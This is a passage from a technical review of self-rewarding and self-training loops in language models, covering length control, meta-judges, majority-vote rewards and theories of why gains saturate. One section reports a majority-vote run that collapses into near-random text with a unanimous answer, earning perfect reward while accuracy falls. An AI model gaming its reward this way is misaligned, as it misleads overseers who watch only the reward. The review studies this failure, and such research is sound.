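| Raw win rate (%) | 16.14 | 26.09 | 27.20 | **28.44** |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 23.52 | **26.74** | 24.82 | 24.01 |
| Average length (characters) | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The model's raw win rate rose in every round, but its length-controlled win rate rose only once, by much less, and then lost most of that gain. Yuan and colleagues reported only raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, so readers cannot tell from their own figures how much of the rise from 9.94% to 20.44% came from length.

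Researchers can also control length when they choose the training pairs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, did this in a method called DICE. The model does not write out a verdict in DICE. After a first round of preference training, the method scores each response y by

reward(y) = β log[ p(y) / p_old(y) ],

which is the quantity that the DPO loss compares between two responses. A response scores highly if the latest training has made it more probable. With this score alone, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The team then subtracted a small penalty per character, set so that the two groups had nearly equal length. In a test on one model, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate after one round from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling it cut the average response to 876 characters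 and lowered the win rate to 14.4%, so the measure does not simply favor short answers.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and two universities, argues that self-rewarding saturates quickly because nothing in the loop directly trains the judge. The method adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgements. For each prompt, the model writes seven responses and grades each one 11 times. It then takes the response whose grades vary most and compares the judgements of that response in pairs. The model trains on the better and worse judgements as well as the better and worse responses. To control length, the method prefers the shortest response among those with nearly the top score and rejects the longest among those with nearly the lowest.

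The team ran four rounds of meta-rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 5,000 new prompts in each, and compared the result with self-rewarding under the same length control. Both started from a length-controlled win rate of 25.47%. Meta-rewarding raised it to 27.85%, 32.66%, 35.45% and 39.44%, and self-rewarding to 26.93%, 30.38%, 34.87% and 35.49%. In the fourth round, self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points, while meta-rewarding gained four. The difference was less clear on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder technical questions, where meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, with 95% intervals of about two points either way.

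These results are better evidence that the method works than for the explanation of why it works. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had developed strong biases. By the second round, the meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. Meta-rewarding's lead over self-rewarding was only 0.6 points in round three and became large in round four, two rounds after the judge's training had ended.

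The trained judge was not clearly better by then either. When each model picked its own best and worst responses, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding model 64.5% of the time and with the self-rewarding model 64.4%. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding judge 57.4% of the time and with the original model 56.0%, a difference smaller than the standard error of nearly four points.

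In the fourth round of self-rewarding, stricter length control lowered the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0% but raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 35.8%. The reported meta-rewarding result used a stricter setting than the reported self-rewarding one. Even the best self-rewarding setting scored 3.6 points below the meta-rewarding result, so tuning length control does not explain the whole difference.

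### Repeating the procedure on other models

Several teams have replicated self-rewarding by using it as a baseline for their own methods. The widest replication, in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers four rounds on five models. The table gives length-controlled win rates for ordinary self-rewarding and counts only self-judged rounds. The teams used different starting models, training data and benchmark judges, so win rates are comparable only within a row.

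| Self-rewarding run (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Llama-3-8B | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | **35.49** |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 18.20 | 20.30 | **21.80** | 16.86 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 12.69 | **15.36** | 14.14 | 13.95 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 10.65 | **12.58** | 11.37 | 10.74 | – |
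| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.52 | **26.74** | 24.82 | 24.01 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3B | 2.99 | **3.93** | 2.74 | 2.57 | 3.37 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 8B | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | **19.92** |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 70B | 19.96 | 29.42 | 33.51 | 33.14 | **35.57** |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 11.45 | 19.82 | **21.66** | 20.24 | 21.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | **26.15** | 25.48 |

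The first round raised the win rate in all ten runs, but only three runs had their best score in the last round. A win rate near 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so small dips like the one for Qwen may be noise. The third-round fall of 4.9 points in the Llama-3-8B run by Chen and colleagues is too large to be noise. DICE also fell sharply in the same round, from 27.55% to 20.61% on Llama-3-8B and from 20.71% to 14.02% on Zephyr-7B. Replacing the written verdict with a different internal score therefore raised the peak win rate but did not prevent a later decline.

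Chen and colleagues suspected that the falls came from using the same prompts in every round, but they did not test this. Other teams' results partly support the idea, since both teams that used a new batch of prompts each round avoided falls of that size. However, Zhou and colleagues drew a new random sample of 4,000 prompts each round, and their models still declined after the first round, so repeated prompts may make a decline worse but are not necessary for one.

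The quality of the judge is a better-supported explanation for the runs by Zhou and colleagues. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, their Mistral-7B judge was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and their Mistral-7B-Instruct judge about 60%. When they ran the same loop on Mistral-7B with a separate, well-trained reward model as the judge, the length-controlled win rate rose in every round, to 12.1%, 14.1% and 15.9%, whereas it fell after the first round when the model judged itself. Wang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since the 3B model ended almost where it began and the 70B model gained 15.6 points.

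The 70B result is the best support for Yuan and colleagues' original claim, because it shows that a large model can improve at following instructions over several self-judged rounds, even after a correction for length. However, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to filter the grading examples and to score the benchmarks, so the models may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences. The evidence is weaker for the virtuous circle, in which the model also becomes a better judge. In the runs by Zhou and colleagues, the self-rewarding models did not become steadily better judges. In the meta-rewarding experiment, the ordinary self-rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 on the fixed pairs slightly less after four rounds than the original model had.

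### Why preferred and rejected answers grow alike

Wang and colleagues propose another reason for the slowdown. Preference training relies on the contrast between two responses, and in self-rewarding the current model writes both. As the model improves, its worst responses improve along with its best. Training also makes its responses less varied, so the two responses in a pair differ less.

The effect on training follows from the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, a DPO update is proportional to

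(1 − σ(m)) × [ ∇log p(w) − ∇log p(l) ],

where m measures how much the model has already widened the margin between the two responses. The first factor always lies between 0 and 1. The second is the change that would make w more probable minus the change that would do the same for l. If the two responses are almost the same, these changes nearly cancel and the model learns little from the pair. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the second factor is at most C‖h_w − h_l‖, where h_w and h_l are the model's internal representations of the responses and C is a finite constant for that pair.

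They then measured the effect on Llama 3.1-8B over four rounds. The difference in quality between preferred and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar. Yet the model's length-controlled win rate rose by 2.4 points in the fourth round, when the difference was already small. The proof does not establish how similar two responses must be before learning stops, because C can be large. The shrinking difference is therefore a plausible cause of slower progress, but it did not stop progress in this run.

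One remedy, temporal self-rewarding, uses responses from different stages of training. Rejected responses can come from the initial model, which stays weak, and preferred ones from a temporary model trained one step ahead of the current one. On Llama 3.1-8B, two rounds of this method raised the length-controlled win rate to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for four rounds of self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation.

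The full method ran for two rounds, too few to tell whether it avoids saturation. A simpler version that changed only the rejected responses ran for four, with win rates of 14.4%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 25.7%. Keeping the weak responses in the comparison made every round better than ordinary self-rewarding, but the last round gained only 0.9 points. On two of the other models, the second round of the full method raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled win rate.

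### Checking one internal judge against another

A model that has gone through preference training can judge a pair of responses by writing a verdict or by applying the probability-based score that DICE uses. Zhou and colleagues compared these methods during self-rewarding on Mistral-7B. The two methods disagreed on 49.5% of new pairs in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third. Two judges choosing independently at random would disagree about half the time.

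The team's solution is to train on a pair only if both judgements prefer the same response, and to add a loss term that pushes the two judgements toward agreement. Under this method, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 14.5%, 18.5% and 24.9% over three rounds, with no sign of saturation. Mistral-7B-Instruct went from 22.1% to 28.8%, 34.8% and 35.0%, so its gains had nearly stopped by the third round.

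Two judges inside one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not guarantee a correct preference. But on RewardBench, their labels were more accurate on the pairs where they agreed than either judge's labels were alone. The method also penalizes longer responses in later rounds, but that explains little of the gain. Removing the penalty from Mistral-7B's last round lowered the length-controlled win rate only from 24.9% to 23.4%.

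### Mathematics without an answer key

Later work mostly confirms that ordinary self-rewarding does little to improve mathematical accuracy. In *CREAM* (2024), a Llama-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.4% to 78.0% after one self-judged round and 77.5% after two, a change within the noise. A version that favors consistent preferences during training reached 81.0% and 81.7% in the same rounds. GSM8K scores barely moved in Zhou and colleagues' self-rewarding runs, and rose from 53.0% to 55.0% over four rounds in Wang and colleagues' Llama 3.1-8B run.

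Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, traced the problem to grading whole solutions. When they tested GPT-4o as a judge, its comparisons of two reasoning steps agreed with humans 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time. In their method, the model writes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs, and continues from the winner. The best and worst candidates become a training pair.

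They ran three self-judged rounds on two Qwen2.5-Math models and averaged the accuracy over six benchmarks, scored against answer keys.

| Average accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | **53.1** |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | **55.7** |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1 | **58.7** | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | **60.6** |

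These averages again depend heavily on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the two smallest benchmarks. Without them, the total gain from judging single steps shrinks from 4.4 points to 2.6 for the smaller model and from 4.7 to 1.3 for the larger. The apparent reversal of the 72B model under whole-solution judging also disappears. Judging steps still produces a modest gain, but judging whole solutions changes the scores almost not at all.

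The loop that judged steps also had considerable outside help at the start. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the grading examples, and a reward model trained on a large public set of labeled reasoning steps selected the pairs. Before self-training began, the resulting judge was 92.8% accurate for the smaller model and 95.6% for the larger. Three rounds of self-training improved the models' mathematics but left their accuracy as judges almost unchanged. Later rounds used more questions (400, then 800, then 1,200), so some of the continued progress may come from the extra data.

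### Training on the majority vote

For problems with a definite answer, a model can use its own majority vote in place of an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common final answer to that problem and 0 otherwise. The model voted again with its latest parameters at every step, so the training had no separate rounds.

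Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With two of the sets, training on the vote reached about the same peak accuracy as training on the answer key, roughly double the starting level. With the third, the 17,398-problem DAPO set, accuracy at first rose just as fast, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the answer key continued to improve it. At 16 problems per step, the peak came during the first pass, before the model had seen 60% of the problems, so repeated problems cannot explain the collapse. Training on the MATH problems led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through them.

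After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earns a perfect reward because the vote is unanimous. The reward rose suddenly just as accuracy fell, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the training was working. Stopping early keeps the model at its peak accuracy, but finding the right moment requires testing it on some problems with known answers.

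*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves why this happens. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of whichever answer is already most likely approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and others the rest of the time. Training on the vote pushes the probability of that wrong answer toward 100%, and accuracy on the problem falls from 30% toward zero. If the right answer had been the most common, accuracy would have risen toward 100%.

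If training affected each problem separately, single-attempt accuracy would therefore end up at the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. The model that Pang and colleagues started from would gain about 15 points on GSM8K and then stop improving. But learning on one problem affects others, so the limit is not strict. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on test problems without showing it the answers, even its majority-vote accuracy improved. The collapse on DAPO shows that training on one problem can also hurt performance on others.

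*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a more hopeful theoretical result, proving that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. The starting model's influence shrinks exponentially over the rounds as training approaches a stable point. In the early rounds, the model rewards its own confident outputs instead of fitting an outside standard. This explains how the loop can become stable, but a stable model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

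Newer methods are designed to prevent the collapse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several, including TTRL-Guard, which checks the vote for signs that correct answers are disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

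The choice of model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested rewards that models derive from their own outputs. Qwen models, which were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, improved on mathematics and science, while Llama models did not. A small Llama model did improve under the same kind of reward after further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The early success of majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B may therefore depend on what that model had already learned.

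## The view that the loop runs out of usable signal

A model trained on its own judgements of its outputs tends to improve most in the first round or two, then level off or decline. One explanation is that a closed loop, which receives no outside information after it starts, can only use the information already in the model's judgements. On this view, the first few rounds use up that information and leave nothing for later rounds to learn from.

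The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which states that processing data can lose information about the world but never add any. Generating answers, scoring them and training on the best ones all process information already in the model. The final model therefore contains no information about the right answers that was not already in the first model or the questions, however many rounds the loop runs.

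If this argument is right, it is puzzling that self-judging ever helps. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) builds on the common explanation that models have "hidden knowledge" that their ordinary answers don't show. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, so a model can sample many answers and pick a better one than it would usually give. Training then makes the model likely to give answers of that kind in one attempt. Once its usual answers are as good as the ones it would pick, further rounds stop helping.

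### Defining the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let f(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the average true quality of its answers, which is simply accuracy if answers are right or wrong. A judge gives each answer a weight w(x,y), such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". Filtering produces a new distribution f_w, in which each answer's probability is proportional to f(y|x) w(x,y). The generation-verification gap is the improvement from filtering alone:

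gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

An absolute gap of five points means more for a model at 90% than for one at 50%, because the stronger model has fewer mistakes left and they are harder to spot. The relative gap therefore divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, then averages over the questions:

relative gap = average over x of [J_x(f_w) − J_x(f)] / [U − J_x(f)]

Here J_x is the average quality on question x, and U is the highest possible quality.

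The link to training takes two lines. Suppose the next model, f′, copies the filtered distribution with an error of at most ε in average quality, so that |J(f′) − J(f_w)| ≤ ε. Then J(f′) ≥ J(f_w) − ε, and since J(f_w) equals J(f) plus the gap,

J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap − ε.

The gain from a round is at least the gap minus the training error and, by the same reasoning, at most the gap plus the training error. The upper limit matters more here because it means that a round with no gap and accurate training gains nothing.

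A gap can vanish for different reasons. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the judge accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Filtering then changes accuracy on that question by

p(1 − p)(a − b) / [pa + (1 − p)b].

The gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero if the model is always right or always wrong, because there is then no mix of right and wrong answers to filter, however good the judge. The gap is negative if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others.

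### The gap across models and tasks

Song and colleagues measured gaps in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, without further tuning, so that earlier self-training would not distort the results. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The simplest method, multiple choice, scored an answer by the probability that the model would label it "Correct" instead of "Incorrect". In other methods, the model wrote a short justification before giving a verdict or a score out of ten, or it compared answers in a knockout tournament.

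Qwen-1.5 7B answered 53.2% of GSM8K questions correctly. Keeping only the answers it accepted after writing a justification raised its accuracy by 4.1 points. The same filter raised the 72B model's accuracy by 3.6 points, from 74.6%. This gain in points, the absolute gap, showed no clear trend with model size, but the relative gap grew. When the models wrote scores out of ten, the relative gap rose from about zero for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15% for the largest, roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

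The team concluded that small models cannot improve themselves. Their figures for Qwen-1.5 0.5B support this, since most of its gaps were zero or negative. The evidence is weaker for the other two small models they name, since Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points with multiple-choice judging, and Llama-2 7B gained up to 2.3.

Some tasks may also lack a gap. Song and colleagues expected this of trivia because they thought a model needs the same knowledge to recall a fact as to recognize it. Qwen-2 72B correctly answered 41.5% of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and filtering changed this by at most 0.3 points. No model gained as much as one point, and a few lost about two. However, the published trivia results cover only multiple-choice judging, which was less reliable than written judgement when both were tested in mathematics.

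Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models do verify facts better than they state them, but only at certain stages of learning. They taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it, and in most cases the gap closed as both abilities approached their limits. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall faded faster than recognition. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

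Half-learned facts might therefore give a self-training loop some usable signal. But Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training, and they mostly supplied the candidate answers themselves. A model may be worse at rejecting its own mistakes than wrong answers supplied to it.

A check that is easy in principle may still be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, whose solutions a simple program can check at once. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing because they could not reliably check a finished grid.

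The gap also depends on how the model judges. The scores from different judging methods were only weakly correlated, and combining methods often widened the gap. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods gave gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points when used separately, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. A gap of zero under one method therefore does not prove that the model has no more usable judgement.

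### The gap over repeated rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using written justifications and yes-or-no verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size, and larger models did not take noticeably longer. On MATH, the decline took about four rounds. This is the most direct evidence for the exhaustion view, because the team measured the signal instead of inferring its loss from accuracy that had stopped improving.

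With multiple-choice judging, the 7B model's gap disappeared after one round. The model and questions were the same as before, so the number of useful rounds depends on the judging method as well as the model. The team found that multiple-choice judging immediately pushes accuracy on each question toward 0% or 100%, whereas written judgement changes accuracy on most questions only slightly. Multiple-choice judging therefore uses up most of its signal in the first round and leaves little for the next.

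Some of the first-round gain came from answer format rather than judgement. After one round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than their initial accuracy plus the gap, and Song and colleagues traced the excess to format. At first, a strict scorer that required a particular format marked some correct answers as wrong, while a more flexible scorer accepted them. After one round, the two scorers gave the same results. Because a model can make this improvement only once, any study that reports accuracy alone exaggerates the difference between the first round and later ones.

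For the 7B model, pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize correct answers that it rarely gives, and so converges on wrong ones.

They tested this by replacing the changing self-judge with a fixed verifier. Pass@k did not fall at large k when the verifier used the true labels. It still fell when the stronger Qwen-1.5 72B was the judge, because that model also accepted some wrong answers and the 7B model converged on them. In this experiment, errors in judgement therefore caused the loss, not repeated training itself, although other work finds narrowing even under a perfect verifier. The test covered one model on one benchmark.

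### A worked example

A simple calculation reproduces both the slowdown and the fall in pass@k. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p). If a judge accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, filtering changes the odds to pa/[(1 − p)b], which is a/b times the original odds. If training copies the filtered answers perfectly, each round multiplies the odds by a/b again.

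Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. On 70% of the questions, its judge accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones. On the other 30%, it accepts wrong answers three times as often as right ones. After two rounds, the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 on the first group and 1 to 9 on the second.

| Round | Accuracy, judge reliable (%) | Accuracy, judge misled (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@10 (%) |
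|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 60 | 98.3 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 66 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 96.4 | 3.6 | 68.6 | 79.1 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The gains over the first four rounds are 10, 6, 2.6 and 0.9 points, much like those in published runs. The judge is as good in the fourth round as in the first. The gap closes because the model has become nearly certain of its answer to every question, so the judge has few differing answers to choose between. Average accuracy cannot exceed 70%, the share of questions on which the judge is reliable, even though the starting model could have produced a right answer to any question.

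A perfect verifier accepts no wrong answers, so the ratio is infinite and a single ideal round would bring every question to 100%. A stronger but imperfect verifier might be reliable on 90% of questions instead of 70%, which would raise the ceiling, but pass@10 would still eventually fall to 90%. This matches what Song and colleagues saw with fixed verifiers.

The same arithmetic appears in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning on rewards that need no answer key. For majority-vote rewards, the ideal update changes the probability p of the most common answer to

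p′ = p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p],

which multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model. Repeated updates push p toward 1, as in the earlier majority-vote proof, provided that the most common answer stays the same and each update raises its probability.

They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Training changed the correctness of the model's greedy answer on only three problems. On the other 22, it only raised the model's confidence in the answer it already gave, whether that answer was right or wrong.

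The worked example assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others, but in real training it does. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. A real loop can therefore exceed the ceiling in the example, or fall below it if harmful changes spread between questions in the same way.

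### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues developed a more general theory of what a closed loop can achieve. They call the process "sharpening" because training concentrates the model's probability on the answers that the model itself rates most highly. Their proofs use a simple rating, the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole response.

A model can need training to find its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time, and the most probable first token may not begin the most probable response. Suppose a response starts with A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 0.3. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that response has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses A and misses the most probable response. Finding the most probable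 response is computationally intractable in the worst case, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. This difference in difficulty is one source of hidden knowledge.

In the theory, a model is sharpened if it puts nearly all its probability on the original model's most probable response to nearly every question. Once that response has a probability above one half, greedy decoding always returns it.

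The cost depends on coverage, meaning how often the original model already produces the response that it rates highest. If y*(x) is that response, the coverage coefficient is

C = average over x of 1/p(y*(x)|x),

or roughly the number of samples needed to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can do better, but only under further assumptions about the structure of the model.

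The theory analyzes a single phase of training and does not predict the number of rounds, but a simple calculation suggests why so few are useful. Suppose the original model gives its top-rated response 1% of the time, and each round trains the model on the highest-rated of 50 samples. The top-rated response will appear among the 50 samples about 40% of the time, so a model that learns to copy the selected samples perfectly will give that response about 40% of the time after one round. After a second round, it will almost always give that response, which was already the original model's top-rated one, so a third round changes almost nothing.

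This argument assumes that the model assigns higher probabilities to better responses. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and Huang and colleagues present it as a hypothesis to test. The theory also assumes reasonable coverage and a network flexible enough to imitate the best-of-many distribution.

The experiments support the central assumption in many cases but not all. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding for only some of them. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak for its confidence to be informative or because the most probable responses were too short to include proper reasoning.

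Training on the chosen responses also raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K, compared with the original model's greedy answers. These are relative improvements at the best point in training, so a fixed training schedule could give smaller gains.

### A model of the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict the whole curve. They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to a set of responses, with lower values taken as better. Let S be the uncertainty of its ordinary responses and V the uncertainty of the responses it selects from several samples using its own scores and confidence. The gap is G = S − V. The model assumes that this gap drives both kinds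 of improvement:

dS/dt = −α(kG − b) and dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), which has the solution

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α−β)t),

where G₀ is the initial gap. S and V follow the same exponential curve toward limits of their own. Each round's gain is therefore a fixed fraction of the previous one, and the gap can settle at b/k instead of zero. Late rounds in the worked example behave in nearly the same way, with each gain about a third of the one before.

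Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of self-training on several small models. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty, while the model's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The fit is a fairly weak test, because an exponential curve with adjustable constants will fit most quantities that fall smoothly and then flatten. Another experiment supports the role of the gap more directly. Among three versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the one already trained with reinforcement learning improved most slowly.

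The equations predict saturation only because the team assumes that α is larger than β, meaning that ordinary responses improve faster than selected ones. If the selected responses improved faster, the gap would widen and the loop would speed up. Song and colleagues' measurements suggest that the assumption is usually right, but the equations do not explain why.

Uncertainty is also a risky measure of ability because it falls when a model grows confident in wrong answers, as happened in the collapsed majority-vote runs. The formula for the limit oddly implies that if two models start with the same V and have the same constants, the one whose ordinary responses start out worse ends up better, because its larger gap drives more improvement. The equations are better suited to describing one run than to comparing different models.

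### Why further rounds can do harm

Sharpening and the solver-verifier equations predict a plateau, but some runs get worse. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) offers a theory of how gains reverse, in which every round removes some noise but also loses some of the signal. A later version, *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, calls the procedure self-distillation, a special case of self-training in which each model learns from its predecessor's predictions.

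The setting is linear regression with more parameters than training examples, so many solutions fit the labels perfectly. Training picks the one with the smallest norm. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each round, the current model labels a fresh set of inputs, and a new model learns from those labels alone. The new model therefore loses any part of the previous model that did not affect those labels.

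The noise from the first labels is spread over all directions in the parameter space, so every round removes a good share of it. The true signal survives longer if it lies in a direction where the inputs vary a lot, because almost every new set of inputs reveals it. But each round still loses a little of the signal, and nothing in the loop can restore it.

In the simplest case, the signal lies in one such direction. Let s be the variance of the inputs in that direction, compared with 1 in every other, r² the strength of the signal and σ² the variance of the label noise. Let τ be the ratio of parameters to examples, minus 1. After t rounds, the error from forgetting is

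F_t = r² s [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²,

and the remaining random error is

N_t = N_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τ r² s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2), starting from N₀ = σ²/τ + τ s r²/(s + τ)².

With s = 25, twice as many parameters as examples (so τ = 1), and both r² and σ² equal to 1, the formulas give these errors:

| Rounds of self-training | Random error | Forgetting | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 1.07 |
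| 1 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | **0.62** |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Two rounds are best in this case, but more label noise makes further rounds worthwhile, and inputs that vary more in the signal's direction slow the forgetting. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the noise and the signal shrink at the same rate, and the total error has no such turning point.

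Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With 40% of the initial labels corrupted, the test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. With 80% corrupted, the error kept falling for all four rounds they ran.

The theory assumes normally distributed inputs, a new and independent set of inputs each round, noise only in the first set of labels, and no filtering. Most language-model loops reuse their questions, and all of them select among the outputs, which can remove errors or introduce new ones. The result shows that repeated copying can produce a best number of rounds even without a biased judge, but it does not predict what that number will be for a language model.

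### What an answer key adds

The argument so far applies to loops in which the model judges its own answers. Checking each new answer against an answer key brings in outside information, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits the model to what it knew at the start. The key's accuracy also doesn't change as the model improves. He et al. make the same point about programs that check code or proofs, and they see such outside checks as the more promising way to extend training.

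The definition of the gap leads to the same conclusion. With a perfect answer key, filtering raises accuracy from p to 100% on any question the model can sometimes solve, so the gap on that question is 1 − p and cannot close until the model solves it every time. By its third round, ReST-EM had nearly stopped improving on MATH's test problems, but its accuracy on the training problems was still rising, so the loop had not run out of signal. The improvement had largely stopped carrying over to new problems, and neither the gap nor the bound describes this.

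Direct comparisons confirm that outside labels change the outcome. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training on majority votes led to the same rise and collapse that Shafayat and colleagues found. The votes had been growing less accurate before the sharp decline. When the researchers masked the wrong votes, performance stabilized. This identifies errors in the votes as the main cause of the collapse, but masking them required the true answers, so the method still needs labels.

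*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares closed loops with training on true labels. One test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always lies and who always tells the truth. A model with 4 billion parameters improved on puzzles with two or three people by training itself, but without true labels it struggled to progress to puzzles with six to eight. Models with about 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with true labels. Smaller models often made correct solutions wrong when revising them. Other studies have found self-improvement in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, so any minimum size probably depends on the task and the model family.

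Outside help has to be better than the model's own judgement to be useful. Sun and colleagues replaced some self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. For Llama-3.2-3B, this raised final accuracy on the MATH training problems from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%. On GSM8K, where the small model already reached 88.7% by itself, the average fell slightly, to 87.9%. The team's theory predicts that the timing of the outside answers hardly matters, and in most of their tests it made little difference. But for Llama on MATH, adding them in the first epoch raised accuracy by 4.3 points over self-training alone, compared with 2.2 points when they were added in the eighth.

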